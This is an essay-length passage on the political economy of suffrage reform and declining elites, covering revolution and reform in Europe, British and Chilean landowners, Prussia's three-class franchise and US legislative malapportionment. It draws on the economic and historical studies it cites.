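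The effect of a revolution on suffrage reform was stronger in countries nearer to it, even after allowing for anything that affected all of Europe in a particular year. This is evidence against the possibility that a liberal mood caused both revolutions and reforms. The effect was almost unchanged when Aidt and Jensen left out everything after 1913, so the upheavals around the First World War do not explain it. In a wider sample of 21 countries, the coefficient for timing was about three-fifths as large, though for many of those countries they could control for little besides war.

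The share of workers in farming had no measurable effect on either the extent or the timing of reform. Industrialization may still have mattered, because slow changes are hard to detect with a model built to identify what was special about particular years. Aidt and Jensen suggest that a revolution abroad triggers reform only in countries that slower changes have already brought close to it. Acemoglu and Robinson proposed that industrialization brought countries closer to reform by raising inequality, which caused unrest. That explanation must be incomplete, since Aidt and Jensen found that more unequal countries responded less to revolutions abroad, perhaps because their elites had more to lose from democracy.

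Przeworski's data cover the whole world, except for countries such as the United States where voting rules differed from place to place. He measured the threat more directly, by riots, strikes and demonstrations, and concluded that the poorer classes gained the vote by fighting for it. However, Aidt and Jensen point out that his test of this begins after the First World War, when most of western Europe had already given working men the vote. They also note that an earlier finding about strikes in western Europe disappears after allowing for fixed differences between countries or between years. The evidence is therefore stronger for threats from abroad than for strikes and riots at home.

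The English riots of 1830 and 1831 are an exception. Farm labourers broke threshing machines and burned haystacks in the name of an imaginary Captain Swing. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies between the elections of 1830 and 1831, and found that nearby riots helped reformers win seats in 1831. The 344,000 people who already had the vote were responding to the riots, and their response was decisive because the first reform bill had passed a crucial stage in March 1831 by a single vote and then stalled. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) examined how members of Parliament voted that March and found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform also mattered.

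Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, doubt that the 1832 Act was mainly a concession. They argue that Grey's party, the Whigs, wanted a Parliament strong enough to restrain the Crown, so that people would trust the state with a professional police force. Spending on police did rise almost immediately after the Act. This may help explain a serious exception to the threat theory. In 1848, during revolutions across Europe, the Chartist mass movement demanded the vote for all British men. Parliament refused, and tens of thousands of special constables, many from the middle class that had gained the vote in 1832, turned out to keep order in London. Britain's next reform came in 1867, when there was no major revolution to fear.

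That reform is one of the 14 on Aidt and Jensen's list that did not come soon after a major revolution. Britain's act of 1884 is another, and party competition explains it better. The Liberals expected to gain from new voters in the counties, and the Conservatives delayed the bill in the House of Lords until they got a say in redrawing the constituencies. Parties change their calculations at every election, so rivalry can explain when a reform happened as well as why. This explanation is hard to test, though, because almost any reform benefits some party.

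The evidence that party competition led to reform is strongest for women's suffrage. Przeworski concluded that once the working class had its own parties, those parties treated votes for women as a way of winning elections. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, found that 44 per cent of the countries that enfranchised women did so gradually, after some men already had the vote. In these countries, politicians supported reform if they faced real competition and expected women to favour their party. French anticlerical politicians, who feared that women would vote as priests advised, blocked the reform in the Senate between the wars. A group with little economic or military power can evidently gain the vote because it is useful to a party.

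Another explanation, proposed by the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico in 2004, is that much of the elite may want more people to vote. When few people vote, politicians can win by handing out jobs and favours, from which most of the elite gains little. With a larger electorate, favours become too expensive and politicians have to offer things that benefit everyone, such as clean water and sewers. More of the elite will want this as crowded towns make disease a danger to the rich as well. British spending on public health did rise after the reforms. Przeworski doubts this kind of evidence because relying on it means assuming that whatever followed a reform was a result of it. Aidt and Jensen found no link between the share of people in towns and the extent or timing of reform, but town population is only a rough measure of the demand for sewers. Even if the theory is right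 about why elites accepted reform, towns grew too steadily for it to explain why reform came in a particular year.

War mattered less than the many reforms around 1918 suggest. Aidt and Jensen found that being at war was associated with an increase of about four percentage points in the share of men who could vote, but did not make a reform more likely in any given year. Przeworski found that the size of a country's army made no difference. He linked the aftermath of war most clearly to reductions in the voting age, most of which came in countries that had already removed their other restrictions. The Netherlands, Sweden and Norway stayed out of the First World War, yet all extended the vote between 1917 and 1919. News of the revolution in Russia had reached all three. Britain fought in the war, but its government had introduced a bill to give more men the vote in 1912, two years before the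 war began.

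## How landed elites kept winning elections as their wealth declined

British landowners in the late nineteenth century already held votes, seats and offices when their main source of income began to fail. In the early 1870s wheat sold in England for about 55 shillings a quarter (roughly 220 kilograms). Railways and steamships then brought in cheap grain from North America, and by 1894 the price had fallen to 23 shillings. Farm rents fell by about a quarter on average over those two decades. They fell much further in the wheat counties of the south and east, where some landowners lost half their farm income.

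Land's share of British wealth had been shrinking for much longer. The economist Thomas Piketty estimates that farmland made up more than half of Britain's wealth in 1700 and about a twentieth in 1910. The historian William Rubinstein traced the largest British fortunes and estimated that landowners made up more than half of the very richest people until about 1880.

David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) dates the aristocracy's fall from these years. Lawrence Stone, reviewing the book in the *London Review of Books*, wrote that landed families had once owned about 75 per cent of the land of England and Wales, and that only a handful of old landed millionaires remained.

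A landowner can lose rent without becoming poor. Rothery's *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935* (2007) examined families in Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire and found that they kept their overall wealth through the farming depression by moving money out of land into safer investments. In the probate records of some 3,000 hereditary peers who died between 1858 and 2018, average fortunes did not start to fall until the generation that inherited titles after the First World War, when inheritance tax rose steeply. The probate figures leave out land held in family settlements, which was most of the land, so they miss much of what the peers lost when land prices fell, but they show that many peers still had plenty of money to spend on politics in 1900.

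### Aristocrats in the Commons and the cabinet

Landed men were a majority of the House of Commons until about the mid-1880s, and they kept their hold on the cabinet for longer. W. L. Guttsman, a historian of the British political elite, classed ministers as aristocrats if there was a hereditary title in their grandparents' generation. By that test, aristocrats were 27 of the 49 people who sat in cabinets between 1868 and 1886, 49 of the 101 between 1886 and 1916, and 25 of the 108 between 1916 and 1935.

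Landowners kept their majority in the Commons for less than ten years after rents fell in the late 1870s, and they kept about half of the cabinet seats for nearly forty. If we instead date their economic decline from the fall in peers' personal fortunes after 1918, their political power did not outlast their wealth, because they had already lost these positions.

Landowners in office also did not always get the policies they needed. Germany taxed imported grain from 1879 and France soon followed, but Britain did not, even as wheat prices fell by more than half. Landed men still had a majority in the Commons for the first several years of that fall. Perhaps those with coal, town property or railway shares did not mind cheap bread, or perhaps they judged that urban voters would never accept a tax on it. Either way, a count of aristocratic ministers overstates how much power landed interests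 still had.

*Franchise Extension and the British Aristocracy* (Berlinski, Dewan and Van Coppenolle, 2014) found no causal effect of the Reform Act of 1867 on the aristocracy's political role, measured by the backgrounds of members of Parliament and by who entered the cabinet. The political theorist Harold Laski had claimed the same in 1928. According to Berlinski and Dewan, the Act increased the number of voters by 97 per cent, but the increase varied greatly between constituencies. If new voters had caused the decline of the aristocratic politician, aristocrats should have lost more ground where the electorate grew more. The paper compared constituencies on this basis, separating the effect of the reform from that of lasting local characteristics.

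Comparing constituencies can't detect a change that affected all of them alike, so it would not show whether party leaders everywhere became warier of choosing peers' sons after 1867. The result is still evidence against the idea that working men promptly voted out the lords' relatives once they got the vote.

Redrawing the constituencies seems to have done more harm to political families. Van Coppenolle (2024), in *Unbreakable Legacies?*, studied the redistribution of 1885, which abolished constituencies with fewer than 15,000 inhabitants. Before the redistribution, 43 per cent of Conservative members and 37 per cent of Liberals had a relative who had entered Parliament before them. She compared members whose seats fell just below the threshold with those whose seats just survived, as the two groups should otherwise have been similar. Members who lost their old constituencies did about as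 well at the next election, but fewer of their relatives entered the Commons over the following decades. The new boundaries had scattered the local agents and loyal voters that these families could have passed on.

Long service did not produce the same advantage. In *Political Dynasties in the UK House of Commons* (2017), Van Coppenolle found that members who narrowly won their first re-election were no more likely to found or continue a dynasty than those who narrowly lost. Nearly half of the members in the 1830s founded or continued one, and the proportion then declined. It was higher among ministers who sat in the Commons, and later members of political families had a better chance of reaching the cabinet only if the relative before them had been in the cabinet. This suggests that connections at the top mattered as well as voters' affection for a name. Not all of these families were landed,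 however. Joseph Chamberlain, whose two sons both led the Conservative Party, made his money manufacturing screws.

### Conservative parties in Britain and Germany

The Conservatives, the party of land, governed Britain for about 17 of the 20 years after the summer of 1885, the period in which rents reached their lowest point. In *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy*, Ziblatt (2017) argues that such successes helped democracy survive. An old elite with a well-organized party can expect to win some elections under a wide franchise, so it has less reason to overthrow the system than an elite without one, which sees each extension of the vote as a permanent loss.

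This is Przeworski's point about every important group having a chance to win. In the coup model described earlier, if a conservative party won half the elections and levied no tax in office, the rich person's average loss would fall from 42 to 21. A coup would then leave the rich person better off only if it destroyed less than 7 per cent of income, instead of 14.

From 1867, Conservative politicians in Britain built a national organization with a central office and professional agents in the constituencies. In 1883 some of them founded the Primrose League, which held teas, fêtes and magic-lantern shows and charged working people very little to join. It also admitted women, who could canvass although they could not vote in parliamentary elections. Unpaid helpers had become far more valuable because Parliament had just put strict limits on candidates' spending. The League claimed over a million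 members by 1891, although its count included lapsed members. Landowners whose rents had fallen could still help by hosting fêtes in their parks and lending the prestige of their titles to its meetings.

The German Conservatives had no comparable organization of their own. Harvard Magazine's *Review of Daniel Ziblatt, “Conservative Political Parties”* describes how the party relied for votes on outside groups, mainly the Agrarian League (a farmers' lobby) and antisemites, who in the 1890s were briefly strong enough to get a denunciation of Jewish "influence" into its programme. Before 1918 the Junkers, Prussia's landed nobles, could manage with a weak party because the Prussian voting system protected them. The revolution removed that protection.

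The landed elites' main party in the Weimar Republic was the German National People's Party (DNVP). It won about 20 per cent of the vote in December 1924 and joined two governments, which suggested that it might come to accept the republic. In 1928 its vote fell to 14 per cent, and Alfred Hugenberg, a newspaper owner who opposed any compromise with the republic, became leader. Many moderates left. By 1930 its vote was down to 7 per cent, and in January 1933 it joined Hitler's cabinet as a junior partner. Ziblatt argues that a party whose leaders controlled their own money, press and activists could have resisted a takeover like Hugenberg's. Pocket's *Why do democracies fail*, a review of Ziblatt's book, quotes his phrase for elites in this position, "too weak to say yes", and contrasts them with British Conservatives, who could treat a Labour government as an unpleasant interval.

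The argument rests mostly on Britain and Germany, which differed in much besides their parties. Britain won the First World War, while Germany lost it and then went through revolution, hyperinflation and mass unemployment. Any of these could have turned German conservatives against the republic, however well organized their party was. The causation may also run the other way, with the Junkers' party weak because they felt secure. They had the army, the civil service and a favourable franchise, whereas British landowners could not keep power without a popular party.

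Party strength is also hard to measure apart from its results. The DNVP had hundreds of thousands of members and, for a time, a fifth of the vote. It was weak only in the sense that its leaders couldn't control it, and the best evidence for that is what happened in 1928. Strong parties also don't always accept democracy. Ross (2018), in *On Unsettled Democratization*, reviewed Ziblatt's book together with *Red Saxony*, James Retallack's history of elections in the German kingdom of Saxony, which gives a somewhat different account. Conservatives dominated the Saxon parliament in 1896 and, with liberal help, replaced a fairly broad franchise with one that shut out nearly all Social Democrats.

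The British Conservatives also wavered in their commitment to electoral rules. After they lost three elections in a row, in 1906 and twice in 1910, their leaders backed Ulster's preparations for armed resistance to Irish self-government, which the elected government was about to grant. This fits Ziblatt's view that elites tolerate elections they can win, but it also means that Europe's best-organized conservative party came close to abandoning the rules after eight years out of office. The party had not yet faced a full mass electorate, which came only in 1918.

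*Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) examines how British members of Parliament voted on franchise bills between 1830 and 1918, and gives more weight than Ziblatt does to falling inequality and the First World War. The two explanations are compatible, since a party and a smaller gap between rich and poor can both make defeat tolerable. With so few countries to compare, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

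### Votes that landlords controlled in Chile

In Chile, landowners kept power by directing the votes of people who depended on them. Many estates, especially in the Central Valley, employed inquilinos, workers who lived on the landlord's property and often inherited their jobs. Before 1958, parties printed their own ballots, so a landlord could hand his workers the ballot he wanted cast and check that they used it.

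*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson 2008) explains why workers complied. Suppose an inquilino's job and house are worth 100 a year to him and his next best job would bring 80. Disobedience would cost him 20 a year, while his vote would almost never change a result, so he votes as he is told. The landlord can then deliver his workers' votes to a party in return for favours. He also has a reason to employ more people than the farm needs, since each brings a vote.

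In May 1958 Chile introduced an official ballot paper that listed all the candidates and that voters marked in private. If landlords had been controlling votes, the reform should have had the most effect where there were the most inquilinos. Baland and Robinson found that before the reform these places supported the right-wing parties, the landowners' traditional allies, much more strongly than other places did. Afterwards the difference disappeared. Chile also lifted its ban on the Communist Party in 1958, which would have helped the left anyway, but that alone would not explain why the change was concentrated where landlords had the most dependent workers.

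The price of land fell too. For a later study, the same two economists collected weekly prices from August 1956 to December 1960 (Bengtsson 2024). The reform lowered prices by about 26 per cent in areas where estates of this kind predominated, according to the abstract quoted in Bellemare's *Land and Politics*. It seems that roughly a quarter of what buyers had been paying was for political control, compared with perhaps two-thirds at Old Sarum. Some of the fall may instead reflect fear that free voters would, for example, raise rural wages or break up the estates.

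That fear was reasonable. The two main right-wing parties' share of the national vote fell from about 30 per cent in 1961 to 12.5 per cent in 1965, and a 1967 law allowed the government to expropriate large estates. The secret ballot was not the only cause, since the right's vote did not fall sharply until 1965, and the Christian Democrats had risen in the meantime. But farming produced little more than a tenth of Chile's output by the 1950s, and landowners had kept far more influence than that share would suggest while they could watch people vote. British landlords lost the same advantage with the secret ballot of 1872, but rents had not yet fallen, so they had the money and time to build another way to win elections. The Chilean right began to do so only after its defeat. Its parties merged in 1966 and won 20 per cent of the vote in 1969.

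### Whether a majority could do the same

The British landowners who did best acted while they were still rich. They bought shares before land had lost most of its value, and their party, the Conservatives, was recruiting shopkeepers, clerks and working men within a few years of the first bad harvests. Landowners gave up control of the party in exchange for these allies. In 1911 it chose Andrew Bonar Law, a Glasgow iron merchant, as its leader, and it went on winning elections long after it had stopped being run by or for landowners.

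Citizens whose work was losing its value would have some advantages over landed elites. They would already have the large numbers of voters that landowners had to recruit, and parties would keep competing for their votes as long as elections decided who governed. But much of their organization depends on wages, through union dues and small donations, and would shrink as wages fell. They would also find it harder to organize early than a few hundred families did. Landowners bought shares, and the nearest equivalent for citizens would be to acquire a stake in whatever was replacing their labour while they could still bargain for it.

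Voters might come to live on payments from the state or from a few owners, worth far more than anything they could earn. They would then be like the inquilino, the tenant laborer on a Chilean estate, who depended on keeping his place. A secret ballot would still keep anyone from punishing a single voter for his vote, but it would not hide how a town had voted, and whoever made the payments could cut them for the whole town.

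## Parliamentary votes in Prussia and the survival of the three-class franchise

Prussia, the largest state in the German Empire, gave more voting power to men who paid more tax. The king imposed this system in 1849, when Prussia was just beginning to industrialize. It lasted in its basic form until November 1918, when Germany was one of the world's leading industrial countries. The Prussian parliament often recorded its members' votes by name, so scholars can see who defended the system and who else gained from it.

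### Three classes and an open vote

Nearly all men over 24 could vote for the lower chamber of the Prussian parliament. Elections began in wards of 750 to 1,749 inhabitants. Officials ranked the voters by the direct taxes they paid. The highest taxpayers, who together paid a third of the total, formed the first class. The men who paid the next third formed the second class, and everyone else belonged to the third. Each class chose a third of the ward's electors. The electors from all the wards in a constituency then met to choose its one to three deputies.

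Prussian men voted aloud, and the third class went first. An official called its members one by one to name their choices, and they all had to leave the room before the second class began. The first class voted last and could hear everyone else's vote. A farm labourer might therefore have to name his choice in front of his employer. Chilean landlords handed their workers ballots, which a Prussian employer didn't need to do.

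Suppose a ward has 171 voters and three electors to choose. A landowner pays 2,000 marks in tax, ten farmers pay 200 each, and 160 labourers pay 12.50 each. Each group pays a third of the total, so the landowner alone chooses as many electors as the 160 labourers. Then a factory owner who pays 6,000 marks moves in, which raises the total to 12,000, and he fills the first class by himself. Officials divide the other 6,000 equally between the second and third classes.

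| | Before the factory | After the factory |
|---|---|---|
| First class | The landowner | The factory owner |
| Second class | 10 farmers | The landowner and 5 farmers |
| Third class | 160 labourers | 5 farmers and 160 labourers |

Without any change in the law, the factory owner now chooses a third of the electors, and five farmers can outvote the landowner in the second class. The workers the factory owner hires will mostly join the third class, which still chooses only one elector.

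The economists Sascha Becker and Erik Hornung report in a VoxEU summary of their research that first-class voters had on average about 17.5 times the voting power of third-class voters. The steel manufacturer Alfred Krupp was the only man in the first class in his ward. But a rich man with richer neighbours could be placed in a low class, especially after 1891, when officials began to rank voters separately within each ward. In 1903 the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, had to vote in the third class.

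### Seats that stayed behind when people moved

Just under half of Prussians depended on farming in the late 1860s, and by the early 1900s it employed about a third of the workforce. The chamber did not reflect this change. The Social Democrats, the party of the industrial workers, had no deputies until 1908, when they won nearly a quarter of the vote. With 25 of the 443 seats still undecided, The Spectator (1908) counted 6 Social Democrats and 198 members of the two conservative parties elected. In 1913 the Social Democrats won 28 per cent of the vote and 10 seats, while the larger conservative party won 15 per cent and 149 seats.

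These vote shares are approximate, because officials had to guess the party of each man who received votes. They may also understate the Social Democrats' support. Only about a third of eligible voters voted in 1913, and turnout was lowest in the third class, where voting could take hours and each vote had little weight.

Old constituency boundaries made the imbalance worse as people moved from the countryside to the cities. A law of 1860 fixed the boundaries, and parliament barely changed them afterwards, apart from adding ten seats in 1906 for Berlin, the Ruhr and Upper Silesia.

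Boundaries also distorted elections to the Reichstag, the national parliament, although men's votes there were equal and secret. Its districts originally had about 100,000 people each, based on the 1864 census, except in a few very small states. Only a new law could redraw them, and the Bundesrat, which represented the state governments, prevented one. By 1912 the largest district, near Berlin, had 1,282,000 inhabitants and the state of Schaumburg-Lippe had about 45,000, yet each elected one member. A vote in Schaumburg-Lippe was therefore worth about 28 times as much, a bigger difference than the average one between Prussia's first and third classes. This is an extreme case of institutional drift under a law that gave men equal votes.

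In the Reichstag election of 1907 the Social Democrats won 29 per cent of the vote and 11 per cent of the seats, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Elections to the Reichstag 1890–1912*. District boundaries cannot explain all of this difference, because in 1903 the party won 32 per cent of the vote and 20 per cent of the seats in the same districts. If no candidate won a majority, the district held a run-off, and in 1907 the other parties combined against the Social Democrats more effectively than in 1903.

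### The vote of May 1912

The three-class franchise survived at least seventeen attempts at reform. The economist Alexander Gerschenkron argued in the 1940s that the Junkers had kept Prussia, and through it Germany, from becoming democratic. But in 1999 the sociologist Thomas Ertman wrote that "it remains to be demonstrated" that the Junkers played a significant role in preventing parliamentary government before 1918. *Does Landholding Inequality Block Democratization?* (Ziblatt 2008) tested Gerschenkron's claim by examining how deputies voted on 20 May 1912 on a bill to abolish the three-class system. Except for some procedural votes, earlier votes on suffrage reform had left no record of how individual deputies voted.

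| Party | Yes | No | Left without excuse | Absent with excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0 | 139 | 0 | 13 |
| Free Conservatives | 0 | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| National Liberals | 45 | 0 | 13 | 7 |
| Centre (Catholic) | 58 | 0 | 33 | 11 |
| Left Liberals | 33 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Poles, Social Democrats and Danes | 22 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 158 | 188 | 47 | 44 |

The two conservative parties had 211 of the 437 deputies, so they could not be sure of defeating the bill alone. It failed because 47 deputies from parties that supported it walked out as the vote began. If 31 of them had stayed and voted with their parties, the bill would have passed.

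Ziblatt estimated how a deputy's chance of voting for reform depended on his constituency. He measured land inequality with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all farms are the same size and close to 1 if a few estates have nearly all the land. The coefficient ranged from 0.49 to 0.94. The table shows the estimated chance of a "yes" vote when one characteristic goes from its lowest value to its highest and the others stay at their averages.

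| Characteristic | Chance at the lowest value | Chance at the highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Land inequality | 96% | 10% |
| Share of workers outside farming | 2% | 89% |
| Share of Catholics | 15% | 69% |
| How well the deputy's party would do under equal suffrage | 8% | 54% |

The land figures come from one of Ziblatt's footnotes. In his main text, he writes that the chance of opposing the bill or abstaining rose from 10 to 96 per cent, but the footnote implies a rise from 4 to 90 per cent.

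Income inequality had no statistically significant effect. Ziblatt had data on it for only about two-thirds of the cases, but the result still counts against the view that conflict between factory owners and workers blocked reform. He concluded that an older, rural kind of inequality did more to block reform.

The effect of land inequality is less solid than these percentages suggest. Most of it comes from the constituencies with the most equal and the most unequal holdings. In the middle 60 per cent of constituencies, where inequality ranged from 0.65 to 0.85, it had almost no effect. It was also statistically significant only when Ziblatt's model allowed the relationship to bend twice, not when the model used a straight line or a single curve. The evidence is more straightforward that land inequality helped elect conservative parties, and Conservatives then voted against reform almost automatically.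 Other things being equal, a Conservative was twice as likely to win in constituencies near the top of the range of inequality as in those near the bottom (48 per cent against 24), while a National Liberal was much less likely to win (11 per cent against 50).

Deputies also had unusually good information about their own prospects. The Reichstag and the Prussian chamber covered almost the same territory in Prussia, so a deputy could compare his party's local results under equal and unequal voting. Ziblatt used this comparison to measure electoral self-interest, taking results from the Prussian election of 1908 and the Reichstag election of January 1912, when the Social Democrats won 35 per cent of the vote and became the largest party. British politicians had no such evidence in 1867 and had to guess how new voters would behave. Ziblatt calls the Prussian situation a "partial-democratization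 trap", because equal votes for one parliament made politicians more determined to keep unequal votes for the other.

### What industrialists gained

The vote of 1912 shows who defended the franchise, but not much about which policies the franchise produced. Becker and Hornung studied all 329 roll-call votes in the lower chamber between 1867 and 1903. They used a method called optimal classification, which did not require them to decide what each bill stood for. It gives each deputy a position on a map so that, for each bill, a straight line separates yes votes from no votes as cleanly as possible. A two-dimensional map put 96 per cent of individual votes on the correct side of the line. Becker and Hornung interpreted one dimension as running from liberal to conservative and the other from secular to religious.

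"Liberal" here refers mainly to economic policies such as low taxes on capital, open competition and private railways. Supporters of these policies did not necessarily want to share power with workers.

Becker and Hornung then measured how unequally the three classes divided voting power in each constituency. Constituencies with more unequal votes elected more liberal deputies, the opposite of what we would expect if the system had served only landowners. Going from a constituency near the bottom of the range of vote inequality to one near the top moved a deputy's position about 20 per cent towards the liberal end. The effect was strongest where large firms, defined as those with at least five employees, were common. Concentrated landownership went with more conservative voting.

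Industrial towns might have elected liberals under any rules, so Becker and Hornung allowed for industrial employment and town population. The link became weaker but did not disappear, and it held even among deputies of the same party. Their explanation is that a few rich manufacturers could easily agree on a candidate.

Landowners lost some votes in the Prussian parliament, including one in 1872 on a local government reform that took away their police powers over the people on and around their estates. But they could still win important votes decades after industry began to overtake them. In 1899 conservative deputies defeated a proposed canal between the Rhine and the Elbe, although the emperor wanted it, because they feared it would bring in cheap American grain.

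Even an income tax could suit both landowners and the richest industrialists. The lower chamber adopted one in 1891 by 322 votes to 40, according to *The Origin of the Modern Fiscal State* (Mares and Queralt, 2013). *Fiscal innovation in nondemocratic regimes* (Mares and Queralt, 2020) found that it shifted the tax burden from land to industry, so landowners had an obvious reason to support it. The richest industrialists could also benefit, because a man who paid more tax could gain voting power. The middle class lost influence, because when the rich paid more, fewer of them were needed to make up a third of the total tax, and people with middling incomes could drop into a lower voting class.

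Prussia's declining landowners used the reforms of the early 1890s to loosen the connection between their wealth and their votes, which lower taxes should have cost them. Many large estates were not part of any municipality, so their owners paid no municipal tax, which they would only have been paying to themselves. When officials assigned voters to classes, they counted these owners as if they had paid municipal tax. Otherwise, some of them would have fallen into the second class.

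Ziblatt's findings and those of Becker and Hornung are compatible, because landowners and industrialists benefited from different features of the system. Industrialists gained influence through the tax classes as soon as they grew rich, without the long wait that Manchester's manufacturers had before 1832. Landowners depended more on old constituency boundaries, open voting and an upper chamber that conservatives dominated. Neither group had much to gain from equal suffrage, which would have given many seats to the Social Democrats. The National Liberals officially supported the 1912 bill, but 13 of them left the room. The franchise lasted 69 years partly because it had acquired newer and richer beneficiaries, so not all of that time should count as power that landowners kept after their decline.

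A vote weighted by taxes would give little protection to people whose earnings were disappearing, since their voting power would shrink with their tax payments. Under equal suffrage, their votes keep the same weight when their earnings fall, so anyone who wants to reduce their power has to change the law, let constituency boundaries go out of date or get around the election result.

### Why it took a revolution

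Reform needed the consent of the lower chamber, the upper chamber and the king, so the 1912 bill could still have failed even if it had passed the lower chamber. The government was willing to consider change, but not equal suffrage. In January 1908 Bülow refused to introduce universal suffrage or the secret ballot in Prussia, as the New Zealand Herald's *Prussian Suffrage* (1908) reported. His successor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, proposed a more limited reform in 1910. It failed because the left insisted on the Reichstag's electoral system and the other parties would not go that far.

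The First World War made unequal voting harder to defend, since men in all three classes were fighting in it. The emperor, who was also king of Prussia, promised reform in 1917, but the lower chamber rejected equal suffrage again in May 1918, when many Germans still expected to win the war. Defeat that autumn set off a revolution that removed the king and both chambers from power within days. On 12 November the new government proclaimed equal suffrage for men and women without needing their consent. The landowners kept their estates but now had to compete for votes on equal terms.

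Bavaria and Württemberg both reformed their voting systems in peacetime in the decade before 1914, so reform in Germany did not always need a lost war. Prussia might eventually have done the same, but all seventeen attempts there had failed. If each attempt had had a one-in-six chance of success, all of them would have failed only about one time in twenty, so the true chance was probably lower. Even at one in six, with an attempt every four years or so, the average wait would have been more than twenty years. These figures are only a rough guide, because many of the attempts were hopeless from the start and the one in 1912 was not.

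The retention lag was at least 18 years if it began around 1900, when industry overtook farming in Germany as a whole. It was about 50 years if it began in the late 1860s, when farming already supported less than half of Prussia's population. The later date is better because landowners were still prosperous in the 1860s. The 18-year figure is a minimum because defeat in 1918 ended the franchise, which might otherwise have lasted longer. A country can lose a war soon after an institution's supporters begin to decline or long afterwards, so an average of lags that ended this way would depend heavily on when countries happened to lose wars, and much less on how long a declining group could have kept its power in peacetime.

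## What happened when unequal electoral districts were redrawn

England's rotten boroughs and the Reichstag's districts became unequal because people moved and no one reallocated the seats. The decision to make districts equal again usually belongs to legislators who owe their seats to the old boundaries.

A simple measure of malapportionment is an area's share of seats divided by its share of population. The political scientists Paul David and Ralph Eisenberg calculated this ratio for American counties in 1961 and called it the Right-To-Vote index. An area with an index of 1 has seats in proportion to its population, and an area with an index of 2 has twice its proportional share.

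Suppose a state has three districts, the Hills, the Plains and the City, each with 100,000 people and one seat. Over forty years, machines replace most of the miners in the Hills and half the district's people leave, though the mines produce as much as ever. The population of the Plains, a farming district, stays at 100,000, while the City's grows to 350,000.

| District | Share of seats | Share of people | Index by population | Share of output | Index by output |
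|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hills | 33% | 10% | 3.3 | 25% | 1.3 |
| Plains | 33% | 20% | 1.7 | 10% | 3.3 |
| City | 33% | 70% | 0.5 | 65% | 0.5 |

The last column repeats the calculation with output in place of population. A vote in the Hills is worth seven in the City, but the Hills still produce a good deal of output. The Plains have the most political power relative to their output, although nobody has moved away.

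Three districts of equal population would give the City at least two seats, leaving the members for the Hills and the Plains to compete for the third. Those two members can block the change by two votes to one, although they represent only 30 per cent of the people. Further growth in the City doesn't alter this, because it adds people but no votes in the legislature.

### The United States from 1920 to 1964

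The census of 1920 found for the first time that more Americans lived in towns than in the countryside. Congress had used every earlier census to share out the seats in the House of Representatives among the states, but this time it could not agree. With 435 seats, eleven states would have lost members. A House committee proposed 483 seats, so that no state would lose any, but the House rejected the increase and the Senate did not pass the bill. Rural members also argued that a census taken in January had missed farm workers who were away in the towns. The next five elections used the figures from 1910. By 1930 California had 4.6 per cent of the population but only 11 seats, an index of 0.55 (its share of seats divided by its share of the population).

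Congress ended the deadlock in 1929 with a law that would reallocate seats after each census unless Congress decided otherwise. After the 1930 census, 27 seats moved between states, nine of them to California. The underrepresented states could win through the legislature alone because the states that expected to lose seats did not control it. But the new law left out an older requirement that districts within a state have roughly equal populations.

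State legislatures were harder to change. Tennessee's constitution required its legislature to redistribute seats every ten years according to the number of voters. It did so in 1901, then for sixty years rejected every proposal to do it again. By then, counties with about 37 per cent of the voters elected 20 of the 33 state senators, and counties with 40 per cent elected 63 of the 99 members of the lower house. One vote in rural Moore County was worth 19 in Hamilton County, which contains Chattanooga. Tennessee's voters could not propose laws by petition, and any change to the state constitution had to start in the legislature or with its consent.

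Tennessee voters turned to the federal courts, which had long avoided the subject. In 1946 Justice Felix Frankfurter had warned the Supreme Court against entering a "political thicket" when it rejected a challenge to Illinois's districts. In *Baker v. Carr*, in March 1962, the Court ruled six to two that federal judges could hear the Tennessee case. Justice Tom Clark wrote that he had looked for another remedy open to the state's majority and found none.

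The Supreme Court did not decide in *Baker* how equal districts had to be. In February 1964, *Wesberry v. Sanders* required US House districts within each state to have populations as nearly equal as practicable. The case came from Georgia, where Atlanta's district had about 824,000 people and the smallest had 272,000. That June, *Reynolds v. Sims* extended the principle of equal population to both chambers of every state legislature. In Alabama, where the case began, about a quarter of the population could elect a majority of either chamber.

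Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote in *Reynolds* that legislators "represent people, not trees or acres" and are elected by voters, not "farms or cities or economic interests". The rural counties had lost both population share and economic weight, but only the loss of population share counted against them in court.

Some underrepresented majorities did not want more seats. Los Angeles County had 38 per cent of California's people but only one of its 40 state senators. Californians still voted down proposals to reapportion their senate in 1948, 1960 and 1962. After *Reynolds*, defenders of unequal districts tried to amend the US Constitution so that states could apportion one chamber by something other than population. In 1965 the US Senate voted 57 to 39 for the amendment, seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

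Rural America kept its extra seats in state legislatures until about 1964. That was about 44 years after it lost the basis for its power, if the loss is dated to 1920, when townspeople became the majority. The lag was about 74 years if the loss is dated to around 1890, when American factories began to produce more than farms by value. Tennessee's 61 years is a different measure, the age of its district map, which was not very unequal at first.

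### Where the money went afterwards

Rural areas' extra seats were evidence of lasting power only if the seats still benefited those areas. Studies in the late 1960s and early 1970s mostly compared states' total spending and found that the rulings requiring redrawing had little effect. Redrawing gave more seats to both cities, which tended to vote Democratic, and suburbs, which tended to vote Republican, so the balance between the parties often changed little.

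Ansolabehere, Gerber and Snyder (2002) estimated in *Equal Votes, Equal Money* that equalizing districts moved about $7 billion a year in state money from formerly overrepresented counties to formerly underrepresented ones. If that figure is in 1999 dollars, it was about 5 per cent of all the money that states gave to local governments around 1980.

The working-paper version, Ansolabehere, Gerber and Snyder (2000), covers some 3,100 counties. It compares the state money each county received per person, relative to the state average, before the rulings (1957 and 1962) and after states had redrawn their districts (1977 and 1982). The average county had a representation index of about 1.65 in 1960, because most counties were small and rural. By the mid-1970s the index was close to 1 everywhere.

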